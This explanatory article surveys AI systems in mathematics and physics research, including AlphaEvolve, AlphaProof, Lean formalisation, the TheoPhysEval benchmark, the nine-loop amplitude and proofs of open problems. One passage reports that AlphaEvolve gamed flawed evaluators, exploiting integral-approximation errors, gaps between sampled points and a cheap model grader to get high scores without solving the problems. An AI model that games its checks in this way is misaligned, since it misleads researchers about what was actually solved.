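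### A pattern in the geometry of knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by calculating invariants, quantities that don't change when someone rearranges the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature, is an even whole number that carries information about surfaces in four dimensions. Others, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot.

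In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected that these two kinds of invariant were related. They trained a small neural network to predict a knot's signature from a list of geometric measurements. Their data included about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and a million random knots with 80 crossings. On knots held back from training, the network got 78 per cent of signatures right, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It was never wrong by more than 2, the smallest possible error.

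This suggested that a relation existed, but not what it was. The team then used attribution, a way of measuring how strongly each input affects a network. For each measurement xᵢ they calculated

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the training loss. A large rᵢ means that a small change in the measurement would change the loss a lot. Three numbers stood out, and all of them describe a tube around the knot. If someone cuts the surface of the tube open and lays it flat, it forms a parallelogram. One side, of length λ, runs along the knot. The other side runs once around the tube, and a complex number μ gives its length and direction. The three numbers were λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A second network that received only these three did about as well as the first.

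The mathematicians combined them into a new invariant, the natural slope, which measures how far the parallelogram leans:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ)/|μ|²

Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) found that a simple linear model using only a hyperbolic knot's slope predicted its signature with 78 per cent accuracy, the same as their neural network, so they no longer needed the network. The slope turned out to be roughly twice the signature, as in two examples from *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*.

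| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ (the stevedore knot) | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −16 |

The team first conjectured that the gap between the two could not exceed a limit set by the volume. Writing σ for the signature, there would be constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every knot with this kind of geometry,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

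Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it was false. Suppose three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction and are given q full twists. For large q, the slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q, so the difference between them grows by about one with every twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so the conjecture fails after enough twists, whatever constants are chosen. Knots with such long runs of twists are presumably rare in random samples, and the team had to construct counterexamples deliberately.

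The corrected inequality, which the mathematicians proved, is

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K)/inj(K)³

Here inj(K) is the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. It was among the next most important inputs in the attribution. Heavy twisting makes it small, which raises the limit on the right-hand side. The examples show that c must be at least 0.234, and the team thinks 0.3 may be enough. The proof divides the space into tetrahedra and uses them to build a surface with the knot as its edge. An older theorem gives the signature from any such surface.

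The network contributed only a shortlist of measurements. Mathematicians chose the question, defined the slope, disproved their own initial conjecture and proved the final result. The accuracy score showed only that a pattern was common in the data, not that it held for every knot.

The same caution applies to the study's other main result, a formula for certain polynomials attached to pairs of permutations. Davies and colleagues proved that the formula works if a related graph is split in one particular way, and conjectured that any similar split would work. They found no exceptions in about 3 million cases and a sample of more than 130,000 larger ones. That is strong evidence, but the first knot conjecture had also passed tests on large datasets.

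In 2022, researchers who were using AI to analyse elliptic curves noticed another pattern, as Burtsev and colleagues recount. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − x. For each prime p, mathematicians can count its solutions in clock arithmetic with p hours and subtract the count from p. The averages of these differences over many similar curves rise and fall in waves as p increases. When plotted, the waves looked like flocks of starlings, so the researchers called the pattern "murmurations". Yang-Hui He, one of the discoverers, co-wrote the account by Burtsev and colleagues. As with the knots, the AI work drew attention to a pattern that people could then see in an ordinary plot.

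### Programs that search for better programs

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, search for mathematical objects with extreme properties, such as the densest packing or the largest set that avoids some pattern. Computer searches usually start with a random object and keep making small changes that improve its score. FunSearch instead changes a program that constructs the object.

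*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why it can help to search among programs that describe mathematical objects. Many of the best objects are regular enough for a short program to describe, while countless mediocre ones have no short description. The search therefore favours objects with some structure.

The user describes the problem in words and supplies a simple starting program. In each round, a language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions. An evaluator, usually code from the user, runs and scores each version. The best versions go into the next round.

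The kissing problem makes a small example. How many equal circles can touch a central circle without overlapping? Suppose all the circles have radius 1. The outer circles then have their centres at distance 2 from the middle, and two of them overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart. For each overlapping pair at distance d, the evaluator adds a penalty of 2 − d. Here are four programs that a model might write for six circles:

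| Program's rule | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| Place a circle every 50 degrees | 1.55 |
| Place a circle every 65 degrees | 0.80 |
| Place a circle every 55 degrees | 0.77 |
| Place n circles, one every 360/n degrees | 0 |

The last program solves the problem. If the score had recorded only whether any circles overlapped, the other three programs would have scored equally badly, and the search would have had no basis for favouring 55 degrees over 50. Georgiev and colleagues found that gradual scores often worked better than pass-or-fail ones.

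With seven circles, the last program has a penalty of 1.85. No program can reduce it to zero, because only six circles fit, but the evaluator cannot show this. A search may fail because no solution exists or because it missed one.

The main test was in higher dimensions, where spheres replace circles. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. Rounding errors left a tiny penalty, but a separate mathematical argument guarantees that an exact arrangement exists nearby. The best proven upper limit was 868, which the team had no way to lower using AlphaEvolve.

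The two systems differ mainly in scale, according to a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Model samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
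| Effect of a stronger language model | None | Better results |

AlphaEvolve can also write programs that search for mathematical objects. Each program has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow request to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. The programs are often hard to understand, but mathematicians can still study the objects these programs find. In another mode, AlphaEvolve looks for a single program that works for every size of a problem, as the 360/n rule does.

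AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, a general-purpose model, in a narrow loop. Gemini only rewrites code, and AlphaEvolve keeps only code that scores well. AlphaEvolve is still much broader than an amplitude transformer, since anyone who can write an evaluator can give it a new problem. Google has used it to speed up AI training, for example. Georgiev and colleagues say it isn't a general-purpose solver, because it needs a score that can improve step by step.

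AlphaEvolve's performance also depends on the general model inside it. On an easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a weak model many times, for a few dollars. On a harder one, the weak model never found the most elaborate constructions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a similar open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method evidently doesn't require Google's own software.

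### The test on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Quanta Magazine reports that it improved slightly on the best known result in 23 cases and matched it in 36. It fell short in the other eight.

Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the right area could probably have obtained any one of these results in a few months. His team took a day or two for each, often without being experts, so the advantage was speed across many subjects. According to the paper, AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

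Some of the records didn't last long. In one problem, about how flat a certain kind of function can be, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with a different method. The AlphaEvolve team ran the system for longer and got 0.961, with a function made of 50,000 steps.

The results also depend a good deal on what people put in the prompts. In one problem, the goal was to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. AlphaEvolve couldn't improve on the record until the team showed it code for a classical construction. In another case, it found much better sets after the team told it only that sets of a certain size existed. It consistently did better when an expert in the problem was using it.

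Setting up a problem took the team a few hours at most on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules needed to guide it to valid solutions. These findings are compatible because many of the 67 problems came from the literature with a quantity to optimise already defined. When research problems are less clearly defined, deciding what to score may be most of the work.

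In the first problem the team attempted, AlphaEvolve exploited a flaw in the scoring. The evaluator approximated integrals, which are areas under curves, and AlphaEvolve kept finding wildly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because of errors in the approximation. For instance, a program that estimates an area by measuring a curve's height at 100 points would miss a tall spike between two of them. Urania's narrow peaks exploited the same kind of gap between test points.

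The team later avoided this on similar problems by allowing only functions made of flat steps of equal width. Other loopholes appeared when an evaluator checked only some points for a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive. Some evaluators relied on a cheap language model, whose mistakes the search could exploit. An object can therefore score highly without solving the intended problem.

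Even a perfect evaluator checks one object at a time, which isn't enough if mathematicians want a construction that works for every prime. Georgiev and colleagues had this difficulty with Kakeya sets. In a finite grid that wraps around at its edges, a Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small it can be. For a p × p × p grid, AlphaEvolve found a set with

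¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛

points, for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini for harder reasoning, wrote a proof of the formula, and AlphaProof turned the proof into one that Lean could check. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

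### Proofs that Lean can check

Lean keeps a list of statements that still need proof, called goals. A person or program applies a tactic, a command that replaces a goal with simpler ones. Suppose the goal is to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The tactic "induction" splits it into two goals. One is the case n = 0. The other is to show that if the formula holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. In the second goal, the tactic "rewrite" can replace the sum of the first n odd numbers by n², which leaves

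n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

The remaining steps are ordinary algebra. Lean's kernel then checks the complete proof, so a badly written tactic can waste time but cannot get an invalid proof accepted.

AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues modelled on AlphaZero, treats proving a theorem in the proof assistant Lean as a game for one player. A neural network suggests tactics, which are steps in the proof, and estimates how promising each position is. A search program then explores the suggestions. If a tactic splits a goal in two, the search must prove both parts. When Lean accepts a proof, the network trains on it and becomes more likely to suggest similar tactics in similar positions.

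This kind of training needs far more problems than people have written in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate millions of ordinary mathematics problems into formal ones. Some of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from them by proving or disproving the resulting statements. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variations and trains on those before it returns to the original.

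Mistranslation matters much more when people want the answer to a particular question. Jiang and colleagues note that experts translated the problems for AlphaProof and a geometry system at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the two systems together earned the equivalent of a silver medal.

Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, also searches for proofs in Lean, but it combines the search with a language model that drafts an informal argument and breaks it into lemmas. Burtsev and colleagues credit it with helping to solve several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They don't name the problems or say how much of each solution came from Aristotle, so it's hard to judge how much the system can do without help.

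### Ramsey graphs from Carnegie Mellon

A project at Carnegie Mellon University shows much more clearly what Aristotle contributed. *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) answered a question from 1982 using both specialised and general systems.

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Ramsey theory studies how large a graph can be before it must contain either s points that are all joined to one another or t points with no lines between them. A graph is "good" for s and t if it contains neither. A good graph is doubly saturated if adding or removing any line would make it no longer good. The pentagon is doubly saturated for s = t = 3, because joining any two unjoined corners creates a triangle, and removing any side leaves three corners with no lines between them.

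In 1982 Charles Grinstead and Sam Roberts knew of only four such graphs, including the pentagon, and asked whether there were more. The Carnegie Mellon team proved that there are infinitely many. For s = 4 and every t ≥ 4, there is one with 6t − 11 points.

The researchers started with a SAT solver, a program that takes a list of yes-or-no variables and conditions, and either finds values that meet them all or shows that none exist. Each variable stood for a possible line between two points. For s = 4 and t = 5, the solver showed that no doubly saturated graph has 18 points or fewer. With 19 points, it was still running after a day. The researchers then guessed that the points might lie on a circle, with two points joined whenever the distance between them around the circle was on a fixed list. With that restriction, they found a graph with the distances 4, 5, 6 and 8.

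The SAT problem became unwieldy for larger t, so the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.1 Pro to write special search code, which found graphs for every t from 6 to 12. They then had nine examples and asked ChatGPT for a general rule. It quickly found the formula for the number of points, 6t − 11, but the lists of distances looked unrelated. The researchers steered it away from some approaches and towards others. It eventually rewrote the lists in a standard form, which revealed a pattern that fitted all nine examples, but it couldn't prove that the pattern always worked.

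A later model, ChatGPT-5.4 Pro, found a proof and a simpler description. If m = t − 2, the circle has 6m + 1 points, and two points are joined if their distance is m or any value from 2m + 1 to 3m.

Part of the proof shows that four points can't all be joined to one another. Suppose they were. Going around the circle, the four gaps between them add up to 6m + 1, and each gap is either m or at least 2m + 1. If two of the gaps were at least 2m + 1, the total would be at least 2m + 2(2m + 1) = 6m + 2, which is too much. So at least three gaps equal m, and two of these must be next to each other. The points at the outer ends of that pair are then 2m apart, which isn't a permitted distance, so they aren't joined.

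The researchers didn't want to rely on a model's proof, because such proofs often contain subtle errors. Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote a more detailed version, which Aristotle turned into more than 1,000 lines of Lean on its second attempt.

This is only partly a success for specialised systems. The SAT solver produced early data and Aristotle produced the formal proof, but the general rule and the first proof came from a general-purpose model in conversation with mathematicians. The SAT solver and Lean made the general-purpose model's work much easier to trust.

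The paper's results also differ in how well they are verified. Lean has checked the theorem about infinitely many graphs. The evidence that no graph with 18 points or fewer works for s = 4 and t = 5 depends on the SAT solver and the researchers' statement of the conditions both being correct. The team also proposes a rule for s = 3 and odd values of t from 17 upwards, which it has tested up to t = 63 but hasn't proved.

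### When the formal statement is wrong

A single missing word can turn a formal statement into the wrong theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if someone formalises the theorem for natural numbers and omits "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept a short disproof of the misstated version. Subtraction can cause similar errors, because 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

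The Ramsey work has the same kind of problem. A graph with only one point has no lines to remove and nowhere to add one, so it would count as doubly saturated for every s and t. Przybocki and colleagues exclude it in their definition. Otherwise, a prover could use it to "show" that doubly saturated graphs exist in every case.

Jiang and colleagues describe several attempts to catch such errors automatically, including a model that scores how well a formal statement matches the original. The score may reduce reviewers' work, but it is a prediction and can be wrong. Reading the statement is usually manageable for a person, because the statement and its definitions may take up a few lines while the proof takes a thousand. It becomes harder when the definitions are new, or when an AI system wrote them too.

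Formal checking is also limited by Lean's library and the available computing power. *SqueezeBench* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents prove upper and lower bounds in Lean for ten quantities. One of them is R(5,5), the smallest number of points for which every graph contains five points that are all joined to each other or five with no lines between them. The best upper bound the agents had proved in Lean was 58, although the published bound is 46.

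Some results are also much easier to check than others. A Golomb ruler has marks at whole-number positions, with no two pairs of marks the same distance apart. The shortest one with 28 marks is 585 units long. Anyone can check that it is a Golomb ruler by comparing its 378 distances. Mathematicians needed an exhaustive search to show that no shorter one exists, and that search leaves no short proof for Lean to check.

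Tao has warned that proofs may start to arrive faster than people can review and absorb them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Formal checking would spare mathematicians much of the reviewing, but somebody would still have to read the statements being proved.

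## Specialised systems and general agents on the same problems

Specialised systems have made discoveries, but a general agent might have made the same ones. Researchers have rarely tested both kinds of system on the same problem under equal conditions. The closest comparisons involve a mathematics contest, a scattering amplitude and an equation for fluids. General systems have now got further than specialised ones on all three, though specialised systems are still much smaller and cheaper to run.

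### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for school students, each worth seven points. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised system for geometry, on that year's problems. Together the two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. One of the four was the hardest in the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved, according to the Korean newspaper 동아일보's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the answers by the contest's rules.

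At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind replaced the specialised systems it had used a year earlier with Gemini Deep Think, because it wanted to test a general reasoning model. Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, and the contest's coordinators graded its solutions. OpenAI also reported 35 points for a general model, but three former medallists chosen by OpenAI graded that model's solutions.

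The problems change every year, so a difference of seven points doesn't prove much. The two systems also work differently. Eom Sang-il, a mathematician at Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told 동아일보 that AlphaProof is slow because it has to prove everything in Lean. If a well-known theorem is missing from Lean's library, AlphaProof must prove it first, whereas Deep Think can cite it, as a mathematician would. Eom expects AlphaProof to speed up as the library grows, and thinks its approach may be better for building up mathematical knowledge in the long run.

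Deep Think's advantage comes with the drawback that someone has to read its proofs. A few graders can do this for six Olympiad problems, but not for hundreds of long research proofs.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

No specialised system could answer the full range of questions in a broad physics exam, so general agents can be compared only with human experts on such tests. The agents did badly until recently. Zhu and colleagues published CritPt, a set of 71 research-level physics problems, in September 2025. At the time, the best model solved only about 5 per cent of them, or about 10 per cent if it could run code.

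*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar test with very different results. The team asked specialists for 50 problems whose answers were unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day without AI. The team calls these "turn-the-crank" problems because they need known techniques and no great originality.

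In one problem, the agent must work out when a certain black hole's entanglement with its surroundings stops growing. A published paper solves the same problem with one more dimension of space. The agent must find that paper or remember it, adapt the equations, and write a program that handles points where the equations break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this. Two of the weaker agents copied the published formulas without changing the number of dimensions.

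Each agent received the problem without hints and usually had eight hours on a small virtual computer. It could search the web on the "realistic" track but not on the "isolated" track.

| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
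| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

The team ran each agent only once per track, so gaps of a few problems may be due to chance. A score of 46 out of 50 has a standard error of about four percentage points, or two problems. The small effect of web search is more striking, because many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

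Astra initially scored nearly 90 per cent. According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, the team gave it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra's response attributed the mistakes to the experts. The experts checked their work and found subtle errors, and in every such case their corrected answer agreed with Astra's. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the faulty answers, now has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them.

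Looking for errors where Astra and an expert disagree can only raise Astra's score. If both had made the same mistake, the answer would still count as correct. The same mistake is unlikely when a long number is calculated twice independently, but some of the experts had used AI tools, so their calculations weren't always independent of the models'.

Astra solved 49 problems, including all five about scattering amplitudes, and failed only one, which no other agent solved either. The task in that problem was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the wording.

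Grading is harder when the answer is a formula, because physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, and twelve models scored above 95 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol got a perfect score, but an algebra program could confirm only 68 per cent of its answers. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, accepted the rest after comparing them with a reference solution. Chandra and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for numerical answers. They also cite recent work suggesting that some physics benchmarks have been graded inaccurately, which would make old low scores hard to interpret. CritPt's first scores also came from models a year older.

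Liu and colleagues also found that models sometimes reach a correct answer by reasoning that doesn't support it, but stronger models do this less often. Such a derivation is a poor guide to solving other problems, though this may not matter to a physicist who wants only the number.

Although agents calculate this well, they have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues say this is because a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research. Physicists first have to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into something they can calculate. If the problem turns out to be too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is just as interesting, and in the team's experience agents are bad at this. When asked for new problems, agents tend to dwell on details that people find dull. The team bases these points on its own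 experience and conversations, not on measurements.

Some calculations matter more than those in the test. In November, the Russian-language report *Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр* (2026) described one that physicists had wanted since 2003. In one theory, a gas of particles can turn into a black hole, and physicists knew that the corresponding change is sudden, like water boiling, when the particles interact strongly. For weak interactions, the answer depends on the sign of a single coefficient, which appears only at three loops. A research version of Claude found

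b = −1.481 × 10⁻³ λ²

where λ is the strength of the interaction. The minus sign means that the change is sudden here too. Several copies of Claude worked on separate parts while another coordinated them, and different programs and methods checked most of the results. One group of coefficients came from only one method, though any error there is apparently too small to change the sign. The work was still a preprint without independent review.

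### Nine loops

The amplitude calculations allow a more direct comparison, because physicists were already training specialised transformers to extend them. In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work on amplitudes, challenged AI companies to solve one of the field's big problems. He suggested several in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, a post on his blog 4gravitons, including the six-particle amplitude in planar N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory at nine loops, when the record was eight.

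Von Hippel chose problems that physicists knew how to solve in principle, but which seemed to need too much computing power. An AI would have to manage with the computers that an ordinary academic can use. He later explained in a guest post on Anthropic's website, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), that computational difficulty seemed a more solid test because nobody can tell how hard a new idea is to find until someone finds it.

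Two Anthropic physicists told him about a month later that Claude had done it. According to the blog post *Some HEP-TH News*, they first asked Claude which of his problems it was most likely to solve, then gave it a one-sentence description of the nine-loop problem and told it to keep working and report its progress every few hours. The fullest account, *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录* on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that the model was the publicly available Fable 5.1, running in a harness for scientists called Claude Science.

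Claude reached the answer in two ways. One applied the bootstrap directly to the amplitude. The other started from a simpler quantity called a form factor, which the specialised transformers had learned to predict. A surprising relation called antipodal duality connects the two quantities. Roughly speaking, it turns one into the other by reading each word of the symbol backwards and changing the letters.

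The second route ran into a memory problem because the equations had 1.85 million unknown coefficients. Claude used the duality to guess part of the answer and symmetry to remove more unknowns, which left about 76,000. A full table of n equations in n unknowns has n² entries, so the smaller table would need nearly 600 times less memory. The remaining rules then left exactly one solution, whereas a wrong guess would normally have left none.

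Translated back into an amplitude, the result has more than 30 billion terms on a single slice of the possible energies and momenta. That is about 18 times as many as at eight loops, and the number grew by about the same factor from seven loops to eight.

Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000 at ordinary prices, mostly for running Claude. The computing for the direct bootstrap took 96 processors a week and cost only about $100. The main obstacle was therefore probably the labour of writing and debugging the programs, which isn't quite the barrier von Hippel had in mind.

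*仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026) reports that the two routes agreed on more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Anthropic has put the files online. Because the same model wrote both sets of programs, an outside check was important. Lance Dixon, who had led the eight-loop calculation, received the result on 1 September and confirmed it after two weeks.

Chinese physicists led by He Song published their own data for two to nine loops on 17 September. They designed the calculation themselves and used GPT-6 to work out some of the constraints. Experts using a general model as an assistant could therefore reach nine loops, as could an agent working almost alone.

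Dixon's group had been training its own transformers to predict higher loop orders. He pointed out that Claude is also a transformer, though perhaps a million times larger. A colleague, Kyle Cranmer, wrote that the group had been beaten to the result and that he wished they had had the time and resources to try. In September, Velie and colleagues published a specialised search that reproduced a known five-loop result.

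Claude apparently relied on methods that Dixon and his collaborators had developed, and Dixon used their tests to check the result. No specialised transformer has yet revealed the formula that seems to connect one loop order to the next. If one did, physicists would learn something that they don't learn from Claude's 30 billion terms.

### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, general models have gone beyond anything specialised systems have done. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. The conjecture concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946, which is how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, most points have four others at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, most points have 12, because points three steps apart in one direction and four in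 the other are also at distance 1 (3² + 4² = 5²). That makes about 6n pairs. Finer grids can give more pairs, but the number grows slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, in the sense that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

A system like AlphaEvolve could search for good arrangements of 100 or 1,000 points, but disproving a claim about all large n requires an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that the family continues to exceed the limit. Noga Alon, Gowers and several other mathematicians have since published a paper of remarks on the disproof.

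The comparison is closer for the Navier–Stokes equations. Wang and colleagues had trained neural networks to find singularities in simpler fluid equations, partly in the hope of later finding one in Navier–Stokes. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth Navier–Stokes flow can develop a singularity in finite time, which would settle the million-dollar prize problem. Thousands of agents had reportedly worked on it for 88 hours. This result came with a formal proof, whereas the networks' solutions were approximate, and Chandra and colleagues count the problem as solved.

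On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had posed about 4,000 problems and reported 372 solved, or roughly 9 per cent, with formal proofs for 127 of them. Mathematicians have to check the other two-thirds or so of the reported solutions by reading them, and OpenAI warned that those could contain errors. The success rate is impressive for open problems, but a mathematician who needs a particular theorem can't count on the system to prove it.

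One of the October results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the primes, have real part 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that these other zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. According to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, the mathematician Jonathan Keating never expected to see even this weaker form proved in his lifetime.

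On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude, soon after Scientific American had judged the problem no closer to a solution. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they worked on the proof for about six weeks, with Alpöge steering the search and Claude developing the arguments. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

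The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several independent proof checkers, two of which are formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They also confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

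In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version, which the two organisations' statement doesn't mention.

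The proof is correct as far as anyone can tell, but nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands it yet, and some mathematicians objected to its release for that reason. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called it "garbled", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. That complaint is about how the proof is explained, and doesn't weaken the evidence that a general model can solve such problems.

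Specialised provers have also solved open problems. Chandra and colleagues cite Erdős problem 728, which the prover Aristotle solved in Lean. But no specialised system has a result comparable to the Riemann proof, and Anthropic and OpenAI can spend far more on computing than most builders of specialised systems.

### Where specialised systems still lead

The clearest remaining advantage of specialised systems is their small size. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model for mathematics with about a billion weights, trained from scratch. The model scored 94 per cent on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school contest. Training took about 1.7 × 10²¹ calculations, which is between ten and a thousand times less than for models with similar scores and nearly 600,000 times less than the limit on total computation that Aguirre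 proposed.

A small model takes little compute to run repeatedly. The team suggests that a larger system could send mathematical questions to many copies of Limite at once and combine the best ideas. The larger system would be a general agent using narrow tools.

Limite may misunderstand a request that isn't about mathematics, or replace it with a mathematical problem that looks similar. Within mathematics, Prignano and colleagues warn that it may struggle with knowledge of the literature and with formal proofs, two of the things mathematicians want most. It also relied on general models for its training, because the material included many synthetic textbooks and worked solutions, much of it presumably written by larger language models.

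Contest problems have short answers and need little background, so they suit a small model. Astra's results without web search suggest that a model must have memorised a great many papers to do research calculations. A model with a billion weights can store far fewer of them, and nobody has shown that such a model can do well on TheoPhysEval.

When specialists have already worked out how to solve a physics problem, their specialised method can also be faster. Yang and colleagues' polynomial method could find a fluid singularity in less time than an agent takes to read their paper. But the agent could then run the same program, just as Claude wrote its own programs for the nine-loop amplitude. Anyone with those programs can now repeat the direct calculation for about $100 without using Claude.

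Lean's kernel guarantees the correctness of any proof it accepts, whether a specialised prover or a general agent wrote it. AlphaProof returns only proofs that Lean accepts, which used to be a strong argument for specialised provers, but general agents now write Lean too. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to produce the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A mathematician with a five-year grant for the same job said that the proof taught him nothing about mathematics but a lot about what formalisation can now do.

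A specialised prover still has an advantage for someone who wants only checked answers. A general model will also produce proofs in ordinary English that look convincing but may be wrong, so the user has to insist on a formal version.

The remaining problems have little or no text to learn from. A model can't learn the signatures of a million random knots or the best layout for a gravitational-wave detector from the literature. Specialised systems got their results on these problems from data, equations or a simulator. A general agent can write its own simulation, and one of the TheoPhysEval problems that Astra solved requires simulating air or water flowing over a flat plate. But that test gave each agent two processors for eight hours, or 16 processor-hours, while Urania's search for detector designs took about 1.5 million.

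Nobody has published a comparison of an agent and a specialised program on problems of this kind in which both had the same simulator and computing budget. An agent might well win by writing something like Urania, but it would then be using a specialised system to do the search.

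## What researchers do and what the systems do

An agent that wrote its own version of Urania would also take over work that Krenn's team did before the search began, such as designing the template and deciding what counts as a good detector. Anyone who wants that work to stay with people needs to know how much of it agents already do. Several physicists and mathematicians have described recent projects in enough detail to show who did what. Most of them took part in the projects, and some work for the companies whose models they used.

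### From question to result

Burtsev and colleagues divide research in mathematics and theoretical physics into four overlapping stages: choosing a question, making ideas precise, proposing conjectures, and solving the problem and checking the result. A useful idea can skip a stage. Richard Feynman's path integral describes a quantum system by combining all the ways something could happen. It has shaped modern physics and helped mathematicians tell knots apart, but nobody has made it fully rigorous.

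Some researchers think AI has advanced further in checking results than in choosing questions. Computers have proposed conjectures for decades. An early program called Graffiti found patterns in networks of connected points that later proved useful in chemistry. But most conjectures that AI systems generate are trivial, already known or false, so experts still decide which ones to pursue.

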